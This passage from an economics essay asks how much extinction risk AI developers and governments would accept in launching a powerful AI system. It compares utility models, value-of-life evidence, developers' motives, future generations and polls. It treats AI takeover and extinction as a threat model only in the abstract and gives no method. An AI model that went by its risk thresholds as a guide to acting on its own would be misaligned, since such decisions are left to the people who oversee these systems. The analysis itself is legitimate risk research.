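We can rewrite this using v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption. By definition, u(c) equals v × c × u′(c). The amount by which u(c) falls short of ū is c × u′(c)/(γ − 1). Dividing this shortfall by ū, which is the sum of the two, gives

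ceiling = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v)

For an average American, whose v is about 6, this ceiling is 14% when γ is 2, the same as before, and 1/13, or 7.7%, when γ is 3. It applies no matter how large the prize is.

For a rich person, v is much higher. If γ is 2, someone who consumes 100 times the average, or about $4 million a year, values a year of life at 699 years of that consumption. Their ceiling on risk is then 1 in 700. The table compares this person with an average American, assuming a successful launch would multiply each person's consumption by ten.

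| Curvature (γ) | Average American | Their ceiling | Someone consuming 100 times as much | Their ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | None | 18% | None |
| 1.5 | 19% | 25% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% | 0.13% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 1 in 131,000 | 1 in 130,000 |

As γ rises from 1 to 3, the average American's limit falls by a factor of about four, and the rich person's falls by a factor of more than 20,000. For someone who already consumes $4 million a year and has 40 years left, raising consumption to $40 million a year is worth as much as 8.7 extra years of life when γ is 1, 19 days when γ is 2, and less than three hours when γ is 3.

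The same correction applies to the founder who would gain $1 billion. If this founder already consumes $4 million a year and would spread the billion over 40 years, the private limit falls from 99% to 16% when γ is 1, to 0.12% when γ is 2, and to 1 in 132,000 when γ is 3. The social limit is 1 in 180,000, assuming that everyone together gains $455 billion. The ratio of the odds of death at the private limit to those at the social limit therefore shrinks from 18 million to about 34,000, 220 or 1.4. When γ is 3, a self-interested founder would accept only slightly more risk than society should.

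If γ is 2 or 3, a billionaire who cares only about money and survival should therefore be less willing than almost anyone else to support a dangerous launch, even if it would make everyone ten times richer.

But most people who build AI systems aren't billionaires. Suppose an engineer consumes $200,000 a year and would receive $10 million from a successful launch. The simple formula gave a private limit of 50% for employees with that much to gain. Including curvature lowers the engineer's limit to about 10% when γ is 1, 1.6% when γ is 2 and 0.25% when γ is 3. So an engineer who put the risk at 5% might rationally go ahead if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), but not if it is 2 or 3.

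### What the data say about curvature

The value of γ matters so much here that it would be good to measure it rather than assume it. One way is to see how the VSL changes with income.

When a person's consumption rises by 1%, the utility of one more dollar falls by about γ percent and the utility of being alive rises by about 1/v percent. The VSL is the utility of being alive divided by the utility of one more dollar, so it should rise by about γ + 1/v percent. Economists call this number the *income elasticity* of the VSL. At v = 6, the elasticity should be about 1.2 when γ is 1, 2.2 when γ is 2 and 3.2 when γ is 3.

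As Lashkari noted, the measured values are mostly lower than this. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 estimates of the VSL from 68 studies of wages in dangerous jobs and compared them with the incomes of the workers in each study. They estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1.0 in other countries. The elasticity was higher among people with lower incomes, which they think explains much of the difference.

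Other estimates vary widely. Viscusi and Masterman cite one analysis that corrects for publication bias and finds elasticities of only 0.20 to 0.38. Costa and Kahn looked at how the VSL changed as American workers' incomes rose, and found elasticities of 1.5 to 1.7. Even those estimates would put γ at only about 1.3 to 1.5.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow described the resulting puzzle in *The Value of a Statistical Life and the Coefficient of Relative Risk Aversion* (2005). Studies of how people invest estimate the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ in Jones's formula, at above 1 and often much higher. A high γ implies an equally high income elasticity of the VSL, but studies of jobs and products estimate that elasticity at only 0.5 to 0.6. Kaplow adds that even a γ below 1 is hard to reconcile with such low estimates.

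If we took the American estimates at face value, γ would be between about 0.3 and 0.5, and the rich would accept more risk than everyone else. With γ at 0.5, an average American would accept a 42% risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption, and someone who already consumed 100 times as much would accept 64%.

That is hard to believe, and so are the predictions at the other end. The next table assumes an average VSL of $10 million and shows what different values of γ imply for the person who consumes $4 million a year. The last column shows what this person would pay to avoid one micromort, which by Howard's figures is the risk from a day or two of American traffic in 1966.

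| Curvature (γ) | VSL of someone consuming $4 million a year | What they would pay to avoid one micromort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.8 billion | 4 hours' consumption |
| 1.5 | $13 billion | 1 day's consumption |
| 2 | $117 billion | 11 days' consumption |
| 3 | $11 trillion | 2.7 years' consumption |

An average American would pay about two hours' consumption to avoid the risk of a couple of days on the road. A rich person might plausibly pay four hours' worth, or even a day's. But if γ were 3, a multimillionaire would pay almost three years' worth, and rich people plainly don't live like that. Even at γ = 2, a multimillionaire would pay more than $100,000. Jones's formula relies on the same assumption that produces these absurd prices when it predicts extreme caution for billionaires at high values of γ, so that prediction deserves little trust.

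Logarithmic utility instead gives implausible answers for large gambles. With γ at 1, an average American would play one round of Russian roulette for about $3.7 million, and the person who consumes $4 million a year would play for about $1.2 billion. Howard's young man would refuse any amount of money. Some people might accept these offers, but a typical person probably would not, and a typical multimillionaire would be even less likely to.

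A single γ may not suit every purpose it serves. In Jones's formula, the same number controls how a person's VSL rises with income, how they feel about a gamble with their life, and how much they benefit from enormous wealth. Economists also use it to describe how readily people postpone spending when interest rates rise. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, bases its value of about 1.5 on this last kind of evidence, which doesn't involve any risk of death. It cites a meta-analysis whose average for the United States implies a γ of about 1.7, and chooses a slightly lower number because households in richer countries seem to have lower values and the model predicts rapid growth.

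The VSL studies bear more directly on the developer's choice because they involve real trades between money and the risk of death, but they cover ordinary workers and tiny risks. They also mostly compare richer workers with different, poorer ones, who may have chosen dangerous jobs for reasons other than money. A developer about to become rich is more like Costa and Kahn's workers, whose incomes grew over time. However, working conditions and attitudes to danger also changed over that period.

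On balance, values of γ between 1 and 1.5 fit the evidence better than 2 or 3. For a tenfold rise in consumption, the person who already consumes $4 million a year would accept an 18% risk of death if γ is 1, but only 1.7% if γ is 1.5. A rich developer could therefore accept a risk of several percent for money alone, but nowhere near 99%.

### Power, fame and control

Some of the people who run AI companies already have more money than they could spend, so they may want something else from a successful launch, such as being the first to build a machine more intelligent than any human, deciding how people use it, or keeping control of their company. Jones's formula leaves out these motives because utility in it depends only on consumption.

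These prizes may lose value more slowly than money does. A founder who owns nine houses gains little from a tenth, but may still want to be remembered as the person who cured cancer. Money can also hold its value better when its owner uses it for something other than personal consumption. A billionaire who wants to build rockets or take over other companies may find the second billion nearly as useful as the first.

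To include a prize like this, we can price it in years of life. Howard does something similar for consumption by asking people which combinations of yearly consumption and length of life they like equally well. Suppose a developer has 40 years left and regards the prize as worth k extra years of their present life. The value of life is then 40 without the launch and 40 + k after a successful one, so the private limit is

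p* = k/(40 + k)

This is the same calculation as for a launch that makes the developer live longer, except that the extra years are imaginary.

A developer would accept a risk of death of up to 2.4% for a prize worth one more year of life to them, 11% for one worth five years, and 20% for one worth ten. When γ is 2, the chance to consume ten times as much is worth only 19 more days of life to the rich developer, which justifies a 0.13% risk. If the same developer values a place in history as highly as five more years of life, the limit rises to 11%, and the money barely changes it.

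Refusing to launch can also leave a developer worse off. Suppose investors would replace a founder who held back, and the founder would mind this as much as losing five years of life. Life without the launch is then worth 35 years instead of 40. If a successful launch would also bring glory worth five years, the founder would accept a risk of death of up to 1 − 35/45, or 22%.

These prizes widen the gap because only one person can be first, and other people don't share the benefit. They raise the developer's limit but not society's, whereas a new medicine benefits millions of people along with the developer and raises both. For the founder in the earlier example, with γ at 2 and a social limit of 1 in 180,000, a prize worth five years of life would raise the gap from about 220 to more than 22,000. Even if extra money loses value steeply as a developer gets richer, that is therefore much weaker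 protection than it first appears.

The danger with this kind of explanation is that it can account for anything. We can say that glory must have been worth ten years to a developer who takes a 20% risk, and less than one year to a developer who takes a 2% risk. The VSL at least comes from wages that people accepted, whereas we have no market data on the value of a place in history. A founder who is already famous might also find that more fame loses its value as quickly as more money does. The years in these examples show how sensitive the limit is to such motives, but they don't measure how strong the motives are.

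Motives like these also need different remedies. A windfall tax could take most of a founder's billion, but not the distinction of having been first. Admiration for restraint might work better. If a founder valued being known for holding back as much as being known for launching, and cared about nothing else the launch could bring, the private limit on risk would be zero.

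## How the social limit depends on who is counted

Measuring the gap also requires a social limit, which depends on who is counted. A government might count only its own citizens, everyone alive, or future generations as well, and the choice can change the limit by a factor of thousands.

### One country or the whole world

A safety measure that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth $10 to an American with a VSL of $10 million, and $3.3 billion to all 330 million Americans together.

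If everyone in the world had the same VSL, the measure would be worth $82 billion. But the VSL is lower in poorer countries, and Viscusi and Masterman found that outside the United States it rises roughly in proportion to income. If it were exactly proportional everywhere, each country's share of the measure's total value would equal its share of world income. Americans earn about a quarter of world income at market exchange rates, so the measure would be worth about $13 billion to everyone alive, which implies an average VSL of $1.6 million. Allowing for lower prices in poorer countries would raise the total to about $22 billion.

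The next table returns to the founder whose system would bring total gains of $455 billion, and supposes that Americans receive all of them.

| Whose lives count | Value of a one-in-a-million cut in risk | Social limit |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, at $10 million each | $3.3 billion | 1 in 7,300 |
| Everyone alive, with the VSL proportional to income | $13 billion | 1 in 29,000 |
| Everyone alive, at $10 million each | $82 billion | 1 in 180,000 |

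A government that counts only its own citizens can make the same mistake as a self-interested developer, because its country gets the gains while most of the people in danger live elsewhere. If every country gained in proportion to its total VSL, the American limit and the world limit would be the same.

If a planner uses the American VSL for everyone so that poor people's lives count equally, the planner should also give extra weight to poor people's gains, because each dollar matters more to them. Otherwise the limit will be too strict for a launch that mostly helps the poor.

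### What the interests of living people justify

Counting only people alive today is enough to justify a lot of caution. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. From published estimates, mostly by the philosopher Toby Ord, they calculate that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

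They then propose a set of precautions, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average.

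At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the government pays all the costs immediately and gets the benefits only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefits to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of this goes to Americans already alive, so the precautions pass the test even without counting future people.

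The weak point is the assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has measured the effect of these precautions, and Shulman and Thornley defend the figure with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. If the true figure were 0.07 points, the benefits to living Americans would no longer cover the cost under these cautious assumptions. But with the values they consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are worth about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

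The case for the AI spending is stronger than the case for the whole package. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. Even under the cautious assumptions, the AI spending would be worthwhile for living Americans if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000.

Countries acting together could justify spending more to reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

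### The price of a life in asteroid defence

Governments don't act as though they accept this argument. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's paper about safety spending, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) estimates how much the United States has spent per life on asteroid defense.

She puts the yearly chance of a collision that devastates the country at about 2.4 in a million. This combines a 1-in-700,000 chance of an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation with a 1-in-20,000 chance of a smaller "city-killer", which has a 2% chance of landing in the United States. She guesses that NASA's work since 2015, including a 2022 test that changed the path of a harmless asteroid, has halved this risk. Over ten years, that removes a risk of about 12 in a million for each of 340 million people, which saves about 4,000 lives on average. NASA has spent $3 billion, or about $750,000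 per life saved, which is a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

If the right value of a statistical life were $750,000 rather than $10 million, a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk would be worth only $250 million to Americans, and the odds at the social limit would be 13 times as high.

The estimate is very rough. Chevalier counts a city-killer that lands in the United States as killing every American. Leaving city-killers out raises the price to about $1.2 million per life. The price could be far higher if NASA can't deflect the largest asteroids, since the one it moved was only the size of a city-killer. Other corrections lower the price, because the protection should last longer than ten years and a very large asteroid would also kill people in other countries. If it killed everyone, and NASA's work has halved that risk too, the price would be about $50,000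 per life.

Chevalier suggests two explanations for the low spending. People may think that extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The second seems more likely, because in a 2023 Pew survey she cites, 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% said NASA shouldn't do it. Countries also have an incentive to let others pay. By her estimate, Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

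The asteroid figure is therefore better evidence of what governments will do than of what they should do. But it weakens Jones's comparison with Covid-19. If spending on a pandemic shows how much Americans value their lives, then spending on asteroids should too, and the two imply very different values.

### Adding future people

Future people have a great deal to lose from extinction, because they would never live. But they may gain little from launching an AI system now rather than later. For example, if AI cured cancer in 2050 instead of 2030, someone born in 2150 would benefit about as much.

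To see how much this matters, take the average American's 13% limit from the previous section, for a launch that makes consumption ten times as high when γ is 2. Suppose everyone alive has this limit. A year of life is worth 6 without the launch and 6.9 after a successful one, so the odds at the limit are 0.9/6, or 0.15. Now suppose that all future people together have f times as much to lose as the living, and nothing to gain. The loss from extinction is then 1 + f times as large, so the odds become

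p/(1 − p) = 0.15/(1 + f)

If future people count for as much as the living, f is 1 and the social limit falls to about 7%. If they count for a thousand times as much, it falls to about 0.015%. A developer with an average stake who counts only their own life would accept a 13% risk in both cases. Expressed as odds, the risk this developer would accept is 1 + f times the social limit.

The limit falls less if the launch also helps future people. In the next table, a gain "a tenth as large" means that future people gain a tenth as much as the living do, relative to what each group would lose.

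| Weight of future people (f) | They gain nothing | Their gain is a tenth as large | Their gain is just as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.6% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.015% | 1.5% | 13% |

The right value of f is partly a moral question. On the person-affecting view that Bostrom adopts in his paper, f is zero. For a planner who counts future people, f depends mainly on the discount rate. With a constant population and a discount rate of 3%, f is about 0.8, meaning that future people have about 0.8 times as much to lose as the living, and the limit is 7.6% if future people gain nothing. At 1%, f is 2.5 and the limit is 4.1%.

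Without discounting, f depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. *The Economics of p(doom)* estimates a few hundred thousand years or more if the only dangers are natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of that if nuclear and biological weapons are included. If humanity would last 2,000 years at its present size, f is about 50 and the limit is 0.3%. If it would last 200,000 years, f is about 5,000 and the limit is 0.003%.

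These limits are so strict that voters might not accept them. Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on *longtermism*, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future is especially important. Its strong form could justify very high taxes to pay for things like underground colonies whose residents never leave. They also think longtermist policy would reduce the risk of extinction by only a little more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would, because the best precautions are already worthwhile for people alive today.

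That second argument is plausible for safety spending, which has diminishing returns, but not for the decision to launch. If a system has a 5% risk of killing everyone, a government that counts only the living might approve the launch, while one that gives future people a weight of 1,000 would refuse even if the risk were a hundred times lower. The two governments could not agree on a cheap set of precautions unless someone could first make the system much safer.

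Shulman and Thornley propose a compromise in which governments count future people to the extent that living people are willing to pay to benefit them. If Americans would contribute $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges to help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe. The same idea can set f. Suppose an average person would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk to their own life, and another $100 to remove the same risk to humanity's future. Then f is 0.1, and the limit falls only from 13% to 12%. This approach respects voters, but future people can't vote or pay, so their protection would depend on how generous living people are.

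### Why longer lives reverse the effect

In one of Jones's calculations, giving more weight to the future raises the social limit instead of lowering it. He uses the model with a single launch decision, assumes that success brings infinite consumption, and lowers the planner's discount rate by 1.45 percentage points.

| Curvature (γ) | Usual discounting | Less discounting | Usual discounting, half the mortality | Less discounting, half the mortality |
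|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If the launch doesn't reduce mortality, the limits fall because later generations would become rich without AI. The limit approaches zero as the discount rate does.

If the launch halves mortality, the benefit is permanent. Without AI, the planner who discounts less uses a rate of 0.55% a year, after allowing for births and deaths. AI lowers the death rate by half a percentage point, which reduces the discount rate to 0.05%. When γ is 2, a year of life with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. A constant utility of 7 for ever is worth 7/0.0055, or about 1,270, at the higher rate and 7/0.0005, or 14,000, at the lower one. People without AI would take time to become rich, which reduces the first number to about 1,230. The planner would therefore accept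 an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1,230/14,000, or 91%.

Most of that increase comes from extra people. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows half a percentage point faster every year forever. It is twice as large as it would have been without AI after about 140 years, and four times as large after 280. A planner who hardly discounts the future would accept almost any risk of extinction for this. Someone who wanted people to live longer, but didn't think a larger population was better in itself, would have no reason to accept a 91% risk.

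Jones anticipates this objection with an example in which the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubles their lifespans, the population eventually doubles and then stays constant. A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. That is much lower than 91%, but still far above the limits when AI doesn't lengthen lives.

Both calculations assume that people will never live longer unless someone launches this system. If ordinary medicine or a safer system would instead double lifespans a century from now, and humanity would survive for another 10,000 years, refusing to launch would delay the benefit for only 1% of that time. In Jones's example with constant births, the delay would lose about 0.5% of all future years of life, so the limit would fall from 50% to about 0.5%. The very high limits therefore support launching a dangerous system only if ageing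 would otherwise never be cured.

### Much stricter limits from a similar model

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner study AI that automates all work and takes over society's important decisions. In the simplest version of their model, the takeover either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner counts future generations but discounts their welfare.

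At a 3% discount rate, the highest acceptable risk is 45% when γ is 1, 0.28% when γ is 1.5 and about 0.001% when γ is 2. The two economists prefer a γ of 1.5. (One passage of the paper prints the middle limit as 0.0028%, but its table and discussion give 0.28%.)

These limits are much stricter than Jones's, mainly because life is worth far more in this model. Its utility formula sets the value of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, so the value of life today depends on how far people's consumption is above that level. The published limits fit a ratio of about 47,000 between current and subsistence consumption, as though someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. The table shows what this ratio implies, and what the limits would be if a year of life were worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's work.

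| Curvature (γ) | Published limit | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Limit with Jones's ratio of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

At a γ of 1.5, the model values a year of life at about $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year, compared with Jones's figure of $250,000. Nothing in the wage studies supports a value as high as $17 million, so the 0.28% limit deserves little weight. With a limit of 16%, the founder's gap of 36,000 in the earlier table would shrink to about 530.

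The paper's result about spending is more robust. When γ is 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's ratio of six, the share is still 80%. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, so living on an eighth of what is available is like getting everything seven years late. That delay is a reasonable sacrifice for removing a 10% risk of death. The calculation assumes that the spending would remove the whole risk.

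Because of discounting, a planner in this model can count future generations and still give almost no weight to people born two centuries from now. With a γ of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner who refuses a 0.3% risk of immediate extinction would accept *certain* extinction in return for faster growth, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years later. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner would accept this only if extinction were at least about 3,600 years away.

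In the paper's results, more patient people accept a higher risk of immediate extinction only when utility has no ceiling. The paper's explanation is that they care more about the benefits of growth, but it omits this condition. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the limit from 45% to 88% when γ is 1, but lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08% when γ is 1.5, for the same reason as in Jones's model.

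### Is extinction worse than the sum of the deaths?

A 10% chance of extinction causes 820 million deaths on average, the same number as if 10% of the world's population died for certain. Jones's planner treats the two cases as equivalent because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Chevalier points out that valuing extinction as the sum of the deaths is an assumption, and Jones notes that many people have a strong instinct that the two cases differ, which could justify a stricter limit.

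The clearest difference is that when 10% of people die, the others can have children and rebuild. *The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that evolution may have made us sensitive to this. A family line can survive separate dangers to its members if some live to reproduce, but it can't survive a danger that kills everyone at once. People may therefore accept risks to their own lives that they wouldn't accept for humanity. The paper deals with this by allowing a higher discount rate, but that doesn't work well for a one-off risk at launch. When γ is 1.5, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 3% makes the planner accept more risk, not less.

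Surveys suggest that people's instinct about extinction depends on whether they think about the future. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study in which only 23% of people said extinction is uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that life in the future would be much better than today.

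If extinction is worse than the deaths alone because of the lost future, the weight f already covers that, and an extra penalty would count the same people twice. But people can have other reasons to think extinction is worse. They might think it terrible to destroy everything earlier generations built, or want their own work and traditions to outlive them, even if they don't believe that creating more happy people makes the world better. A planner can include such reasons by treating extinction as k times as bad as the sum of the deaths, which divides the odds at the limit by k. The 13% limit falls to about 7% if k is 2, and to 1.5% if k is 10.

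Some people would lower k instead. Chevalier notes that philosophers don't all agree that extinction is bad, and cites Torbjörn Tännsjö on the question. Her asteroid figure would also fit a k of about a tenth, if government spending reflected what people want. The limit would then rise from 13% to 60%. But in this example everyone shares the danger and the gains equally, and each person would refuse a risk above 13% for their own sake. A planner who accepted 60% on their behalf would be ignoring what all of them want. Concern for humanity as a whole can therefore be a reason to set the limit below 13%, but indifference to extinction isn't a good reason to set it higher.

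## What developers' statements and conduct show

The three views also differ on how real developers behave. If the gap is very large, we would expect developers to take risks that nobody would take on everyone's behalf, but if it is small, we would expect the danger to their own lives to hold them back. Developers' statements and conduct provide some evidence about this, but it is limited.

A developer who launches a system they believe has a 10% chance of killing everyone is willing to accept a risk of at least 10%. That figure reflects all their motives, including money, fame, the hope of a longer life and concern for other people, so it doesn't measure the private limit, which leaves out concern for others. A developer who launches because they think the risk is one in a million reveals almost nothing about how much risk they would accept, since a cautious developer and a reckless one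 might both do the same.

Most people who give alarming estimates don't decide on launches. Suppose an engineer thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that resigning would lower this by 0.01 percentage points. At a VSL of $10 million, the reduction is worth $1,000 to the engineer, so even a modest salary is reason enough to stay. Across everyone alive, the same reduction would prevent 820,000 deaths on average. An engineer who believed these numbers and stayed for the salary would be giving strangers' lives almost no weight. But an engineer who works on safety may think that resigning would increase the risk, and would then stay whether the risk was 10% or 90%.

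### What they say about the risk

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate of the danger and several others. The next table adds a 2023 survey of AI researchers; *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives its wording and results.

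| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | 10% to 20% | Human extinction caused by AI |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | Up to 20% | "The risk", which Axios doesn't define |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment |

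Only Hubinger's and Hinton's figures are clearly about extinction alone. Amodei's 25% may include disasters that most people would survive. If, for illustration, a fifth of the disasters it covers killed everyone, his estimate of extinction risk would be 5%. The actual fraction matters a great deal to a self-interested developer, who might survive some of the other disasters and be rich.

People also disagree about what counts as doom. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal survey on an online forum, about 80% of 21 respondents said that losing control of the world to AI wouldn't count unless something worse happened too. Someone who counts loss of control as doom could report a much higher probability of doom than someone who doesn't, even if both expect the same future.

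Amodei's more recent statements don't include a number. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies and governments act, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He writes that Anthropic would stop if he ever stopped believing that anyone could build AI safely.

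This is consistent with his 25%. A forecast for the whole world has to allow for careless companies and hostile governments, while "very small" describes the risk if people made the right choices. But the conditional estimate makes his conduct hard to interpret. The models in the earlier sections concern the probability of extinction a developer would accept, and Amodei says only that he would stop if he thought safe AI was impossible, which is a much weaker condition. A developer who thought safety was possible, with an 80% chance of achieving it, could still carry on.

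People at the same company can also disagree about whether the condition still holds. According to Axios, Hubinger said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe care and competence can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. This suggests that estimates of risk aren't independent of the wish to continue, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong, and Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers could make the risks much worse. If wishful thinking leads a developer with a fairly cautious limit of 5% to mistake a 10% risk for a 1% risk, it will launch and expose everyone to the 10% risk.

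Companies could publish limits on the risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews the documents in which developers explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. One developer's framework describes what a dangerous system could do, such as helping a non-expert build a biological weapon, but doesn't specify how much risk the company will accept. The review recommends setting a maximum for each kind of danger, preferably as a probability and a severity. Outsiders could then at least check whether a company had stayed within its limits.

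### Why they say they continue

Amodei gives his reasons in more detail than most. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He says he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

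This is close to the longevity argument, but he doesn't say he would accept a higher risk of extinction to save his own life. The story about his father concerns how much delay harms other people. Either a purely selfish person or someone who cared only about patients they would never meet could give the same reason.

Amodei's conduct fits the longevity models better than his personal history does. He writes that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because AI systems were then too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He says today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Binder's and Bostrom's models likewise favour waiting when safety research is progressing quickly, and Bostrom expected this to happen late in development.

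A slowdown of that length could suit even a selfish developer. In Binder's model, a person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying each year and should accept a two-year delay if it lowers the extinction risk from 10% to below about 5.4%. A healthy 25-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.2%, should accept it if the risk falls below 9.6%. If Amodei is right that the extra time would greatly reduce the risk, self-interest would be reason enough for him to want the delay, provided competitors also wait.

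He also argues that if careful companies didn't build AI, humanity would lose the benefits or authoritarian governments would build it instead. His company therefore tries to start what he calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy its safety practices because employees and customers prefer them. In the November essay, he says the aim was to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic.

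If he believes his company makes the world safer, his decision to continue doesn't show how much risk he would accept, because even someone unwilling to add any risk would run such a company. He could still be mistaken about its effect, since a leading company that shows what is possible also encourages others to hurry. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei also acknowledged that money matters, describing the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". Quartz read the passage partly as the head of an AI company positioning himself. His admission is fairly good evidence that commercial pressure affects the industry, because he gains little by inventing it, but it doesn't show how much the pressure affects him.

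### The risk people say they would accept

Very few people have said what probability of catastrophe they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did in 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he defines his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says it "might be as high as 0.02" (2%).

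If Aaronson counted only his own life and had 40 years left, a 2% limit would mean the answers were worth about ten extra months of life to him. But he plainly cares about the harm an existential catastrophe would do to everyone else, so he might accept a higher risk if only his own life were at stake. His prize is also unusual, because he asked for neither money nor a cure for ageing.

Some readers took the Faust parameter for a prediction. Aaronson explained that he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, which happened to match the parameter. That risk alone would put him at the limit of what he would accept, but he thought the race was at least about as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

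One question in the forum polls was how high the probability of doom would have to be before developing AGI became unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but at most seven people answered, all of them volunteers from a community already worried about AI. One person chose 80%, partly because they expected a world run by AI to be quite pleasant for humans. The sample is too small to support any conclusion about what people in general would accept.

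In the discussion below the polls, one critic argued that accepting a probability of extinction is morally the same as choosing what share of the world's population to kill. Even a 0.01% risk would then amount to almost a million deaths, which the critic thought no benefit could justify. The critic also objected that nobody may take such a risk for everyone else on their own authority. The organiser replied that billions of people will die over the coming decades without AGI, and asked whether a vote at the United Nations would make the risk acceptable. The objection about authority applies even if a developer and society would accept the same level of risk.

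A better survey would state both the danger and the benefit, as Kruger's informal online vote, *Should we build ASI*, does. It offers a 90% chance of a world where medicine has cured all diseases, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance of extinction. Under Bostrom's simplest model, a person with 40 years left should vote yes, even if they discount the future at 3%. Under Jones's formula, with γ at 2 and no gain in lifespan, an average American who would otherwise never get richer should also vote yes. Jones's planner, who expects ordinary growth to continue, should vote no. Answers from a representative sample would help decide between the models, but an open online vote mostly attracts people who already have strong opinions.

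The questions in national polls are vaguer. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico in mid-September 2026. The Blaze (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Asked what to do, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. In the fuller wording given by the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, the first group said AI was already good enough and the second cited the benefits that more advanced AI could bring.

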